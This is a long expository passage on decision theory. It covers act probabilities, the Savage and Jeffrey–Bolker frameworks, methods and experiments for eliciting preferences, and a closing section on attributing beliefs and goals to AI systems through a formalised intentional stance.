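Hájek also argues, as does Elliott (2017) in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, that the thesis conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, the new probability of a proposition should equal its old probability given the evidence. Elliott is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. If deliberation removes such beliefs, his confidence must disappear while he chooses and return afterward, which conditionalization never allows.

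In his later talk *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn limits his principle to acts "presently at issue". People can predict their future choices by predicting the situations they will face. They can even predict the choice they are now making, but this prediction follows from the decision and contributes nothing to it. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova likewise treats the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to consider while deliberating. These versions are easier to defend, and they leave room for the beliefs that an observer wants to discover. Elliott points out that a belief can exist without playing any part in a decision. Similarly, Savage's agent may prefer rain to dry weather even though this preference never affects her choices.

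Some theories of choice do use an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Suppose a traveller must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city where he has predicted she will go. Whichever city she chooses, she thinks his prediction is 90% likely to be right. If p is her probability of going to Aleppo, her probability that Death is there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If she thinks she is 75% likely to go to Aleppo, she should think Death is 70% likely to be there. Damascus then looks safer, so she leans towards it, which raises her probability that Death is there. Her probability of going to each city settles at 50%, where the two look equally dangerous.

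*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes this kind of process, in which the probability of an act rises at a rate proportional to its advantage in expected utility. Hájek credits the idea to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and takes it as a counterexample to Spohn's claim that act probabilities have no role. The counterexample is good because the traveller's opinion about where she will go changes her opinion about where she should go.

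The example also shows that a ban on act probabilities would rule out other probabilities too. If the traveller thinks Death is 70% likely to be in Aleppo, then her probability of going there must be (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. In 1977 Spohn recognised and accepted that an agent with no probabilities for her acts can't have unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on them. But an observer can ask the traveller how likely she thinks Death is to be in Aleppo and how reliable she thinks his predictions are, and then use the same calculation to work out her probability of going there, without offering her a bet on it.

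### What representation theorems leave out

Elliott is interested in the dispute because Savage's theorem leaves out an agent's beliefs about her own acts and about anything that depends on them, such as whether she will eat dinner tomorrow. The same gap appears in any theorem that treats acts as functions from states to outcomes, even one that lets states depend on acts. If even one state leaves open whether the agent performs an act, the proposition that she performs it isn't a set of states. If every state settled what she does, there would be no point in comparing what different acts would achieve in the same state.

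This weakens a well-known argument that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. According to this argument, rational preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them has beliefs that form a probability function. But a diner could satisfy all the axioms and still be 70% confident that she will order only red wine and 70% confident that she will order only white. Her rankings of acts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Savage's probability function doesn't assign a probability to either proposition. We could extend the function to both propositions, but many extensions fit the same preferences, including some that break the laws of probability.

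Spohn and Levi think an agent's beliefs about what it will choose are of no use in making that choice, so they wouldn't mind a model that leaves them out. Some philosophers even see the omission as an advantage of Savage's theory. Elliott thinks it matters, but he doesn't conclude that everyone should use Jeffrey's theorem instead. An observer can reason from behaviour to attitudes using the common-sense assumption that people tend to act in ways that get them what they want, given what they believe. In Jeffrey's theory, people value every proposition at the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could be true, which isn't part of common sense. Jeffrey's preferences are also attitudes themselves, so a theorem that starts from them does little to explain beliefs and desires in terms of behaviour.

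### Good news and good choices

Broome uses a game that David Lewis described in 1979 to show how a preference between propositions can differ from a choice. A woman and her twin must each decide, separately, whether to be nice or nasty:

| | Twin is nice | Twin is nasty |
|---|---|---|
| She is nice | 5 each | 0 for her, 7 for her twin |
| She is nasty | 7 for her, 0 for her twin | 1 each |

Each twin cares only about her own payoff. They also think very much alike, and both know it. If the woman believes that her twin will make the same choice as she does with probability 0.9, then

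Des(she is nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

Des(she is nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

So by the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability, she should be nice. But being nasty dominates being nice, because she gets 7 instead of 5 if her twin is nice and 1 instead of 0 if her twin is nasty. Most people who have considered the case conclude that she should be nasty. Her being nice is evidence that her twin will be nice, but it does not cause her twin to be nice.

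Broome thinks such cases are common. A worker who considers only her own interests may find that joining a union is good evidence that similar workers will join, although she would get the same benefits without paying dues. A government may know that the public usually predicts its monetary policy. Expanding the money supply is then evidence of inflation, and holding it steady is evidence of no change. But expanding leads to a better result than holding steady, whatever people already expect.

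Broome replies on Jeffrey's behalf that these objections apply only to a theory of decision. As a theory of valuation, Jeffrey–Bolker gives the right answer about the twins. If the woman learned that she was going to be nice, she would have good reason to be pleased, because her twin would probably be nice too. Broome therefore distinguishes two senses of "prefer". A selfish twin prefers being nasty in the decisional sense, because that is what she ought to do, but prefers being nice in the valuational sense, because things would probably be better for her if she were. He adds that causal decision theory cannot express the valuational sense.

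Valuations must eventually guide decisions, as Broome accepts, or there would be no point in making them, but they can do so indirectly. A government may need to calculate how good various policies would be for people before it decides, and it does not have to measure this by what those people would choose.

An observer who confuses the two senses will misread the woman's beliefs. Let m be her probability that her twin will match her. The desirability of being nice is 5m, and that of being nasty is m + 7(1 − m) = 7 − 6m. These are equal when m = 7/11, or about 0.64. Suppose m is 0.9, and she is selfish, follows the causal rule and chooses to be nasty. If the observer takes her choice to show which act is more desirable, he will wrongly conclude that m is below 7/11. To learn her ranking in Jeffrey's sense, he would have to ask which act she would rather learn she is going to perform.

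He couldn't work out exactly how likely she thinks she is to be nice even if he knew her complete ranking. Suppose her probability of being nice is 0.5 and nothing in her ranking is better than 7 or worse than 0. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, the same ranking fits any probability between about 0.32 and 0.74.

### Two rules in one framework

Jeffrey's framework can express both of the rules that disagree about the twins. Let K range over what Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls dependency hypotheses, which specify how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. For the twins, there are two: the twin will be nice whatever the woman does, and the twin will be nasty whatever she does. The evidential and causal values of an act A are

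Evidential: Σ P(K | A) · Des(A and K)

Causal: Σ P(K) · Des(A and K).

Both rules use the same probability and desirability functions and differ only in how they weight the hypotheses. Evidential theory weights each hypothesis by its probability given the act, while causal theory uses its unconditional probability. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that Lewis regarded this as essential. If the woman thinks her twin is 50% likely to be nice, the causal values are 2.5 for being nice and 4 for being nasty. For any probability q that the twin is nice, the causal value of being nasty is higher by 1 + q.

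Hájek argues that causal theory needs act probabilities too. The woman's probability that her twin will be nice is 0.1 + 0.8 times her probability of being nice herself, so she can't assign the first without assigning the second. These probabilities don't affect how causal theory ranks her acts in this game, but they do affect the ranking in the traveller's case.

Levi and Spohn draw opposite conclusions from the view that decision models shouldn't contain act probabilities. Levi argues that the two rules can conflict only if the agent has such probabilities, so the puzzles that divide them aren't proper decision problems. He concludes that his thesis undermines both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory. Spohn thinks his version supports causal decision theory. An agent who has no probabilities for her acts treats them as having no causes within her model of the decision, and an act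 without causes can be evidence only for its effects. On Spohn's view, the woman's choice gives her no evidence about her twin, so she should be nasty.

### What does being nice reveal?

Suppose an observer sees the woman choose to be nice. She may be a selfish evidential reasoner who puts the probability of a match above 7/11, or a causal reasoner who cares about her twin. Let w be the weight she gives to each unit of her twin's payoff, compared with 1 for her own. If her twin is nice, being nice is worth 5 + 5w and being nasty is worth 7, so being nice is better when w is above 0.4. If her twin is nasty, being nice is worth 7w and being nasty is worth 1 + w, so being nice is better when w is above 1/6. A causal reasoner with w above 0.4 will therefore be nice whatever she expects her twin to do.

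The observer can't tell from her choice which of these explanations is right, and mixtures of the two also fit. If an evidential reasoner gives a match a probability of 0.6 and her twin's payoff a weight of 0.1, she values being nice at 3.58 and being nasty at 3.46. Neither the probability nor the weight would be high enough by itself to make her nice.

Savage's framework excludes some of these explanations. If the observer treats the twin's two choices as states, no probabilities could lead a selfish agent to be nice, because being nasty gives her a higher payoff in both states. So if she is nice, he must conclude that she gives her twin's payoff a weight of more than 1/6, even if she doesn't care about her twin at all. An observer who assumes the evidential rule may instead mistake affection for a belief that the twins think alike.

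Knowing how often twins actually match wouldn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how likely the woman thinks a match is. *When to take one box, when to take two* makes a similar distinction between an outsider's probability that a prediction is correct, based on past cases, and the chooser's own probability.

The observer could learn more by offering the woman a different choice, between 5 for each twin and 7 for herself with nothing for her twin. Her twin would have no decision to make, so her choice would not be evidence about what her twin will do. A selfish agent takes the 7 under either rule, while an agent whose weight on her twin's payoff is above 0.4 takes the 5 each. This test works if she cares about her twin as much here as she did in the original game.

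Economists have studied how far choices in games can separate these motives. In *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) model players who behave as if their own choices affected what they can expect from their opponents. They show that the behaviour of a group of players essentially determines the numbers in the model. In *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016), they prove that in prisoners' dilemmas the model is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity. So a pattern of choices across many games can provide evidence that a single choice can't, although the numbers still depend on the observer choosing the right kind of model.

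### Acts the agent is certain not to take

Once the woman has firmly decided to be nice, she may give probability zero to being nasty. Under austerity, "I am nasty" is then no longer in the algebra and has no desirability, so she can't compare it with the act she has chosen. This is no problem while she is deliberating, since Levi's weaker thesis also requires her to treat every option as a serious possibility until she decides. But some options are never serious possibilities. The diner is certain she won't drink petrol, presumably because it would be so bad for her. If "I drink petrol" isn't in her algebra, the framework can't express this reason.

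She could avoid the problem by giving the act a tiny probability, but its desirability might then be misleading. Spohn says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter and would do it only in unusual circumstances, for instance if the temperature rose above 20 degrees or someone offered him 1,000 marks. News that he was going to wear shorts would therefore be good news, even if he would hate to wear them on an ordinary winter's day. To learn how he feels about wearing them on an ordinary winter's day, an observer would have to ask about "I wear shorts on a cold day and nobody pays me", which he may be certain won't happen.

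Herrmann and colleagues regard austerity's limits on counterfactual reasoning as a strength, and they reinterpret much of that reasoning as learning for future choices. In their example, one of two rooms contains $100 and the other is empty, and the agent learns what was in both before she faces the next pair. Suppose she finds nothing in room A and thinks the money will be on the same side next time with probability 0.8. Entering the next room B is then worth $80 to her, and entering the next room A $20. She can work out both values without assigning a value to something that didn't happen.

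They accept that this doesn't work for every counterfactual, because it can't explain regret about a choice that the agent will never face again. A reader of their post raised a harder case, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one clear box, and puts $1 million in another clear box if he predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. An agent who considers only what is still possible would take both boxes if both were full. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so she gets $1,000. She may learn to behave differently in later rounds, but she can't do so if there is only one round.

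The same reader mentioned counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him after tails. Before the toss, she would like to be someone who pays. Once she has seen tails, heads is impossible and drops out of her algebra, so she no longer has a reason to pay. Philosophers disagree about whether she should pay, but those who think she should can't justify it by what is still possible for her.

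Austerity also affects the choice between evidential and causal rules. Suppose the woman is certain that her twin will match her. Then "I am nasty and my twin is nice" and "I am nice and my twin is nasty" are both impossible for her. The evidential calculation uses only the payoffs of 5 and 1 from the two matching outcomes. The causal calculation also uses the 7 and the 0, which belong to propositions that are no longer in the algebra. Herrmann and colleagues concede that some causal theories would violate a strict form of austerity, but they think that even with these additions Jeffrey–Bolker requires fewer impossible comparisons than Savage does.

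An observer who accepts austerity must therefore ask about each option while the agent still thinks she might take it. If he arrives after the woman has decided, he can ask what she would do in another game, but her answer helps explain her first choice only if she sees the two games as alike.

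## Which framework do methods for eliciting human preferences assume?

Researchers who want to measure someone's beliefs and values usually ask her about gambles, which commits them to the assumptions of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. An interviewer could instead ask which news she would welcome more, as Jeffrey's framework suggests. But her answers would usually be consistent with a range of beliefs, and the interviewer couldn't use payments to encourage honest answers. Experiments suggest that people violate axioms of both frameworks, though how often depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question.

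### Gambles, bets and scores

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure the utility people assign to living with an illness. For example, an interviewer asks a patient with chronic knee pain to imagine an operation that restores perfect health with probability p and otherwise kills her. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent between having the operation and living with the pain. Suppose perfect health has utility 1 and death has utility 0. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, living with the pain has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

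This method, also used for the three holiday destinations, relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity and Independence axioms. She must also believe the stated odds. If she privately thinks the operation is safer than the interviewer says, she will accept it at a lower p, and he will conclude that her pain is worse than it is. If she is certain that no such operation exists, the question also violates austerity.

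Matching probabilities measure belief. The interviewer asks whether the respondent would rather have $100 if it rains tomorrow or $100 if a wheel stops on red, and varies the red share of the wheel, p, until she is indifferent. Then

P(rain) · u($100) + (1 − P(rain)) · u($0) = p · u($100) + (1 − p) · u($0),

so P(rain) = p. Both bets have the same two prizes, so he doesn't need to know how much she values money. He does need Savage's P4, or a different prize might give a different answer. He also has to assume that $100 is worth as much to her in rain as in dry weather, which state-dependent utility would rule out.

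With a proper scoring rule, the experimenter asks for the probability directly and pays the respondent according to how accurate it turns out to be. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports r might receive 100 · (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if it rains and 100 · (1 − r²) dollars if it doesn't. Suppose her real probability is 0.8. An honest report earns her $96 if it rains and $36 if it doesn't, or $84 on average. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she expects $80, and if she reports 0.5, she gets $75 for certain. In general, reporting r earns her 100 · (r − 0.8)² dollars less on average than reporting 0.8, so she expects the most money when she reports honestly.

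This argument assumes that she maximizes expected utility and that her utility is proportional to money. If her utility is the square root of the payment, her best report is about 0.74, because she gives up roughly $3 if it rains to gain $9 if it stays dry. The interviewer can avoid this problem by letting the score determine her chance of winning a single prize. Her attitude to larger and smaller sums then doesn't matter, provided that she evaluates a chance of a chance as von Neumann and Morgenstern require.

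### Asking which news is better

A Jeffrey-style interviewer asks which of two pieces of news the respondent would welcome more. Consider an employee whose company will promote her, leave her in her present job or lay her off. She would most like to hear about a promotion and least like to hear about a layoff. The interviewer asks her to compare "you will be promoted or laid off" with "you will stay in your present job". If she would welcome the two equally, the averaging formula implies that

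P(promoted) · [Des(promoted) − Des(stay)] = P(laid off) · [Des(stay) − Des(laid off)].

As with the two farmers, several combinations of beliefs and desires fit this answer. The quickest way to narrow them down is to ask whether she thinks a promotion or a layoff is more likely.

The employee does not have to imagine a lottery that decides her career, and the interviewer can ask about her own acts, such as whether she would be pleased to learn that she is going to resign. But he cannot reward an honest answer. Someone who misstates her preference between two bets may get the one she likes less, whereas the employee loses nothing by misstating which news she would welcome. If the interviewer could make the news she prefers come true, he would be offering her a choice between acts, and the twins' game showed that a person may choose one act while hoping to learn that she will perform another.

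People rarely say "you will be promoted or laid off" unless they know something, so an employee asked about that proposition may react to the hint that a reorganization is coming. The interviewer also has to make clear that he is not passing on information.

### Do people follow the sure-thing principle?

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to each bet, so these preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle. No probabilities fit them either, because the first preference requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Ellsberg relied on informal answers, not a controlled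 experiment, but the pattern is a problem for anyone who uses matching probabilities. A respondent might match black with a 1/4 chance on the wheel, yellow with 1/4, and "black or yellow" with 2/3, which is more than the sum of the other two.

Jeffrey's framework can accommodate the same choices if the respondent thinks the experimenter has stocked the urn against her. Suppose she gives black a probability of 1/4 if she bets on black, and yellow a probability of 1/4 if she bets on "red or yellow". Red has a probability of 1/3 whatever she does. She then has a 1/3 chance of winning if she bets on red and 1/4 if she bets on black, and a 2/3 chance if she bets on "black or yellow" and 7/12 if she bets on "red or yellow". This explanation is much less plausible if she chooses which colours the bets will be about after someone has filled the urn.

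Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, tested the sure-thing principle more directly. They asked students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) reports that 98 students took part. *Brainwave Phase Stability* reports that 69% would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 35% without knowing the result.

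Tversky and Shafir suggest that the winner and the loser of a gamble have different reasons to play it again, and that someone who doesn't know the result has no clear reason. They support this by observing that people obey the sure-thing principle once they are aware of what they would do in each case. An interviewer may therefore get different preferences from the same person by changing the order of the questions.

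Showing that anyone violated the principle requires comparing each person's answers, because the percentages alone don't prove it. If 69% accept after a win and 59% after a loss, at least 28% must accept in both cases, and the 35% who accept without knowing the outcome could include all of them.

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) describes a second experiment by Shafir and Tversky that gives stronger evidence. Participants played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, which have the same structure as the twins' game, with "defect" for "nasty" and "cooperate" for "nice". They defected on 97% of trials when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that he had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. Participants played each game under all three conditions, so in at least 81% of the sets of three choices they defected under both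 informed conditions. Since they defected only 63% of the time when told nothing, at least 18% of the sets violated the sure-thing principle.

Whether such choices also violate Jeffrey–Bolker depends on whether the act is probabilistically independent of the event. Suppose act A is better than act B whether or not event E is true. Each act's desirability is an average over those two cases, weighted by their probabilities given the act. If P(E | A) = P(E | B), the weights are the same for both acts, so A must be better overall. But if A makes the worse case more likely, B can be better overall.

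In the repeated gamble, suppose desirability is proportional to money. Counting the first result, playing again is worth $250 after a win and −$50 after a loss, while stopping is worth $200 and −$100. If the first gamble is equally likely to have been a win whatever she decides now, playing again is worth $100 and stopping $50. Stopping is better only if the probability that she has already won is more than 1/6 higher given that she stops than given that she plays again. Few people would take their own decision as evidence about a coin that has already landed, so a person who would play again after a win and after a loss, but not when she doesn't know the result, almost certainly violates Jeffrey–Bolker too.

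The Prisoner's Dilemma is different, because a player may reasonably think that other students reason as she does. Her cooperating is then evidence that the other player has cooperated too, but only while she doesn't know his choice. With the payoffs of the twins' game, a selfish evidential reasoner who thinks the probability that they choose alike is above 7/11 will cooperate if she doesn't know his choice, but defect once she learns it, whatever it is. This pattern violates Savage's theory but is consistent with Jeffrey's.

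Some psychologists take such results as evidence against ordinary probability theory and model them with the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Nasu and Maruyama reply that the usual argument treats every uninformed player as certain of what the other will do. If players can instead be uncertain, an ordinary probability model can match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100%. That removes the need for quantum models, but a model that fits any three rates doesn't explain why people chose as they did. It also doesn't restore the sure-thing principle, since a selfish player who thinks the two choices are independent gains by defecting whatever she expects the other player to do.

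Replications have had mixed results. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated two of Tversky and Shafir's 1992 problems with 890 people online. In the first, people can pay to delay a decision about a holiday until they know whether they have passed an exam. The effect was at least as strong as in the original (effect size 0.30, compared with 0.22). In the second, a repeated gamble, the effect size fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero. The gamble effect is the clearer violation of Jeffrey–Bolker, so the failure to replicate it weakens the case against that theory.

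### A lottery worth less than its worst prize

Jeffrey's theory assumes averaging, though not the sure-thing principle. *The Uncertainty Effect* (Gneezy, List and Wu, 2006) directly challenges averaging. It reports experiments with more than 1,000 participants in which people valued some lotteries below their worst prize. *When Risk is Weird* (Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2016) gives an example. One group would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 gift certificate from a bookshop. Another group would pay only $16.12 for a gamble that was sure to win either a $50 or a $100 certificate, with equal chances.

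If we describe the gamble as "I get the $50 certificate or the $100 certificate", averaging requires its value to lie between the values of the two certificates. Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require this too. Different people valued the gamble and the certificate, so the experiment didn't show that any particular person's preferences violated averaging. But if the two groups were alike, some members' preferences must have violated it.

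Another experiment, by Doron Sonsino, did ask the same people about both. *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* (Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues, 2009) reports that Sonsino's participants valued a lottery below either of its prizes in almost 12% of cases, and 27% did so at least once. Rydval and colleagues suspect that some of these people misread the long written instructions, which is harder to rule out in an online experiment.

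They tested this explanation by making the lottery visible. The experimenter put two certificates, identical except for their value, into a bag, and students in Prague said how much they would pay to draw one. In real-money purchases, numbered balls stood for the certificates. On average, 53 students offered 84% of the cheaper certificate's face value for a draw, while another 53 offered 63% for the cheaper certificate itself. The students thus valued the lottery above its worst prize, as they must if a lottery's value is an average of its prizes' values.

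Rydval and colleagues also describe a study by Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen in which 29–43% of participants passed a comprehension test after a purely verbal description. With a coin flip or a spinner, 69–87% passed. The effect seemed to occur only among participants who failed the test. But Uri Simonsohn found the effect with clearer instructions, and up to 92% of people who read similar instructions understood them. His *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008) argues that people simply dislike uncertainty.

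*Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?* (Ahler and Sood, 2023) found that wording explains much of the effect. In its first survey, 37% of respondents preferred $25 in cash to a $50 gift card, but 62% preferred the cash to a lottery between a $50 and a $100 card. Adding a sentence that said the lottery guaranteed at least a $50 card reduced that share to 45%. In a second survey, 24% chose cash over the card and 40% chose it over the lottery, but only 21% chose it over the lottery when the survey said that 50 of every 100 players win $50 and the other 50 win $100. When the stakes were small real bonuses, the lottery was more popular than its worst prize.

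Simonsohn later suggested instead that people may pay less for any purchase with a strange, unexplained feature, and that lotteries for gift cards are strange in this way. Mislavsky and Simonsohn tested this by making a riskless purchase equally odd. In a laboratory experiment with 219 people, some of whom made real purchases, participants would pay $38.70 for a $50 gift card, but only about $30 to open a locked box and take the same card out. They valued a risky box more, and would pay $39.24 to open one that held a $50 and a $100 card and take one card without seeing its value.

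If this is right, the original result need not violate averaging. "I get a $50 card from a strange lottery" and "I buy a $50 card" are different propositions, and the second is not one of the lottery's possible outcomes. People might value the lottery below an ordinary purchase and still value it above its own worst outcome. Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge that they did not test a purchase that was risky but not odd, so they can't rule out that risk matters in ordinary transactions too.

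The method of asking also matters. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found the effect when people had to name a price. Mislavsky and Simonsohn report that it did not appear when Moon and Nelson asked people to choose, but Ahler and Sood found it in hypothetical choices. The effect is robust in some interviews, but it is weak evidence that people who understand a disjunction rank it below its worst part.

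### Do the theorems define anyone's beliefs?

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that failures like these prevent the theorems from defining what real people believe and want. If a person's beliefs were whatever the theorem derived from her preferences, anyone who violated the axioms would have no beliefs. Besides Allais's example, Meacham and Weisberg mention people who would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that such a shopper gets extra utility from a large percentage discount, but if we count every bias and impulse as part of utility, it no longer measures what she is trying to achieve.

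Meacham and Weisberg reject the reply that the axioms are a useful approximation. They argue that other theories at the same level of abstraction fit human choices better, such as cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. They also argue that the parts of expected utility theory that do hold approximately are already common knowledge, for example that people stake more on what they are more confident of.

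Another reply treats the axioms as a standard people ought to meet. Meacham and Weisberg object that even someone who met the standard might not have the beliefs the theorem assigns to her. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how, but still prefers to keep her safe. His preferences obey every axiom, so the theorem assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

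The philosopher David Christensen tries to close this gap with a further norm. If you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that this norm constrains only the order of your degrees of belief. Formulas like Zynda's 9p + 1 preserve that order, so the norm can't show that your degrees of belief should be probabilities.

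These arguments show that the theorems shouldn't be used as definitions, but an interviewer only needs a measurement method whose errors he understands. Suppose the patient with knee pain treats a 0.9 chance as if it were 0.7. The standard gamble then gives the pain a utility of 0.9 when the correct figure is 0.7. Matching probabilities avoid this error if she distorts the chance of rain and the chance on the wheel in the same way, because the distortions cancel. Ellsberg's example suggests that many people don't, because they treat known chances, such as the wheel's, differently from unknown ones, such as the chance of rain.

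Averaging many answers doesn't remove errors that all go in one direction. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, model how the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a price can produce such errors. An interviewer who treats the axioms as a standard also can't easily tell which answers to correct. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of identifying mistakes in choices about risk: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether they choose the same way in situations where that is clearly a mistake. The methods gave conflicting results about which choices people could improve and which attitudes to risk were legitimate.

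### People who have no preference

The methods above also assume Completeness, which means that people have a preference between any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is only a disposition to choose, because a person who faces two options has to do something, but it can fail if a preference is a judgment about which option is better, because she may not have made that judgment.

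Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose a donor can't rank the two options, and the interviewer improves the first by adding a free book for each new reader. If she had been indifferent, she should now prefer the first option, but she may well still be unable to rank them.

Jeffrey suggested that rational preferences may have gaps as long as they are coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps could be filled without violating any requirement of rationality. For example, suppose a respondent prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to a 40% chance of $100, and prefers a 60% chance of $100 to the bet, but hasn't ranked the bet against any chance in between. We can complete her ranking by giving rain any probability between 0.4 and 0.6. By contrast, someone who prefers a $100 card to a $50 card but ranks "I get one or the other" below both already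 violates averaging, so adding preferences can't make her ranking coherent.

Bradley regards standard decision theory as essentially correct for people who have an opinion on everything relevant and have thought through its implications, but he thinks we rarely meet these conditions. His account of people with incomplete attitudes starts from Jeffrey's propositions and adds conditionals. He bases imprecise beliefs on preferences that can be coherently extended, and he allows for possibilities a person hasn't thought of. On this kind of account, we can represent someone by all the pairs of probability and desirability functions that agree with her preferences. She prefers A to B only if A is more desirable according to every pair.

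We can apply coherent extendibility to Savage's framework too, but there the completed ranking has to include the impossible acts.

A respondent who is forced to choose between the bet on rain and a 50% chance of $100 may invent her answer on the spot. Bradley discusses how someone with gaps can decide, either by making up her mind or by using a decision rule that doesn't require precise opinions. The interviewer can at least let the respondent say that she has no preference, and ask again later to see whether her answer is stable.

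Gaps in a ranking differ from the ambiguity between the two farmers, whose rankings were complete. The pairs of functions that fit the respondent who is unsure about rain would complete her ranking in different ways. If she thinks about the weather and forms a firmer opinion, some of those pairs will no longer fit. However long the farmers thought about which news they would welcome more, their answers could not distinguish them.

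## When does behaviour justify attributing beliefs and goals to an AI system?

An observer studying a machine usually starts with its behaviour, not with a preference ranking. The observer can record what the machine does after each input and, with a copy of the software, run it again with other inputs. Researchers call a complete record of this kind a policy. It gives the probability of each possible next output for every history of inputs and outputs. Unlike a ranking, a policy describes only what the machine does, so the observer must decide what the machine's options are and what it expects from them. Language models can also produce statements about their preferences, but behaviour is the only evidence available for every AI system.

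The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They ask which beliefs and goals an observer can attribute to a system without contradicting its behaviour, and take no position on whether a thermostat or a language model is truly an agent.

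### Every policy is optimal for something

McGregor and colleagues assume that the system has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and that the observer knows how it would respond to every sequence of inputs, which no real observer does.

He then imagines an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system doesn't receive. The goal attributed to the system is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy has a higher probability of achieving this, the system's policy is optimal for that environment. The observer may then say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted success there. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

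Take a thermostat that switches on after the reading "too cold" and off after the reading "too warm". Imagine that an inspector comes once, at step n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and that success depends on what he finds. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Attributed belief | Success when the inspector comes |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | The switch runs a heater | The heater is on in a cold room or off in a warm one |
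| Discomfort | The switch runs a cooler | The cooler is on in a cold room or off in a warm one |
| Obedience | Breaking the rule once ruins everything | The thermostat has never broken its rule |

Under each description, the thermostat's policy is the only optimal one. It is certain to succeed, while a thermostat that did the opposite at the second step would succeed with probability at most 3/4. The second description reverses both the belief and the desire in the first, and the two changes cancel. The third can be adapted to any deterministic system (one that always responds to the same history in the same way) by replacing the thermostat's rule with that system's own.

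McGregor and colleagues prove in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that every system is optimal for some environment, and that a system can be uniquely optimal if and only if it is deterministic. Consider a faulty thermostat that tosses a coin at each step. It is optimal for an environment in which nothing it does affects success, but so is every other policy. It can't be uniquely optimal in any environment, because its chance of success is an average over the deterministic policies that the coin might produce, and at least one of those must do at least as well.

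The comfort description determines a single policy, but other descriptions can fit that policy too. McGregor and colleagues point out that the representations allowed by the classic theorems are related by fairly simple transformations, whereas the environments that fit a policy can be completely different in kind.

The attributed beliefs must also make sense over time. Suppose a robot needs to succeed at least once in two steps. At the first step, it has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and entering room X, and a 0.1 chance of failing and entering room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. At the second step, pressing A brings success in X and pressing B brings success in Y. Pressing A gives a 0.9 probability of at least one success, while pressing B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the optimal robot presses B.

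We can describe this robot in two ways. McGregor and colleagues' updating rule, "value-laden filtering", conditions on both the sensor readings and the supposition that success has not yet happened. The robot then counts as certain that it is in Y. Alternatively, we can use ordinary Bayesian updating and redefine the goal so that success can happen only once. The robot then counts as 90% sure that it is in X, where it has nothing left to gain. For some systems with too little memory, even value-laden filtering fails.

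### When the observer chooses the states

Savage's framework allows similar freedom if the observer doesn't know which states the agent has in mind. *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* (Grabiszewski, 2016) uses a version of Ellsberg's urn with one red ball and two others that are each green or blue. A woman makes the usual choices, betting on red rather than green, but on "green or blue" rather than "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours fit both choices.

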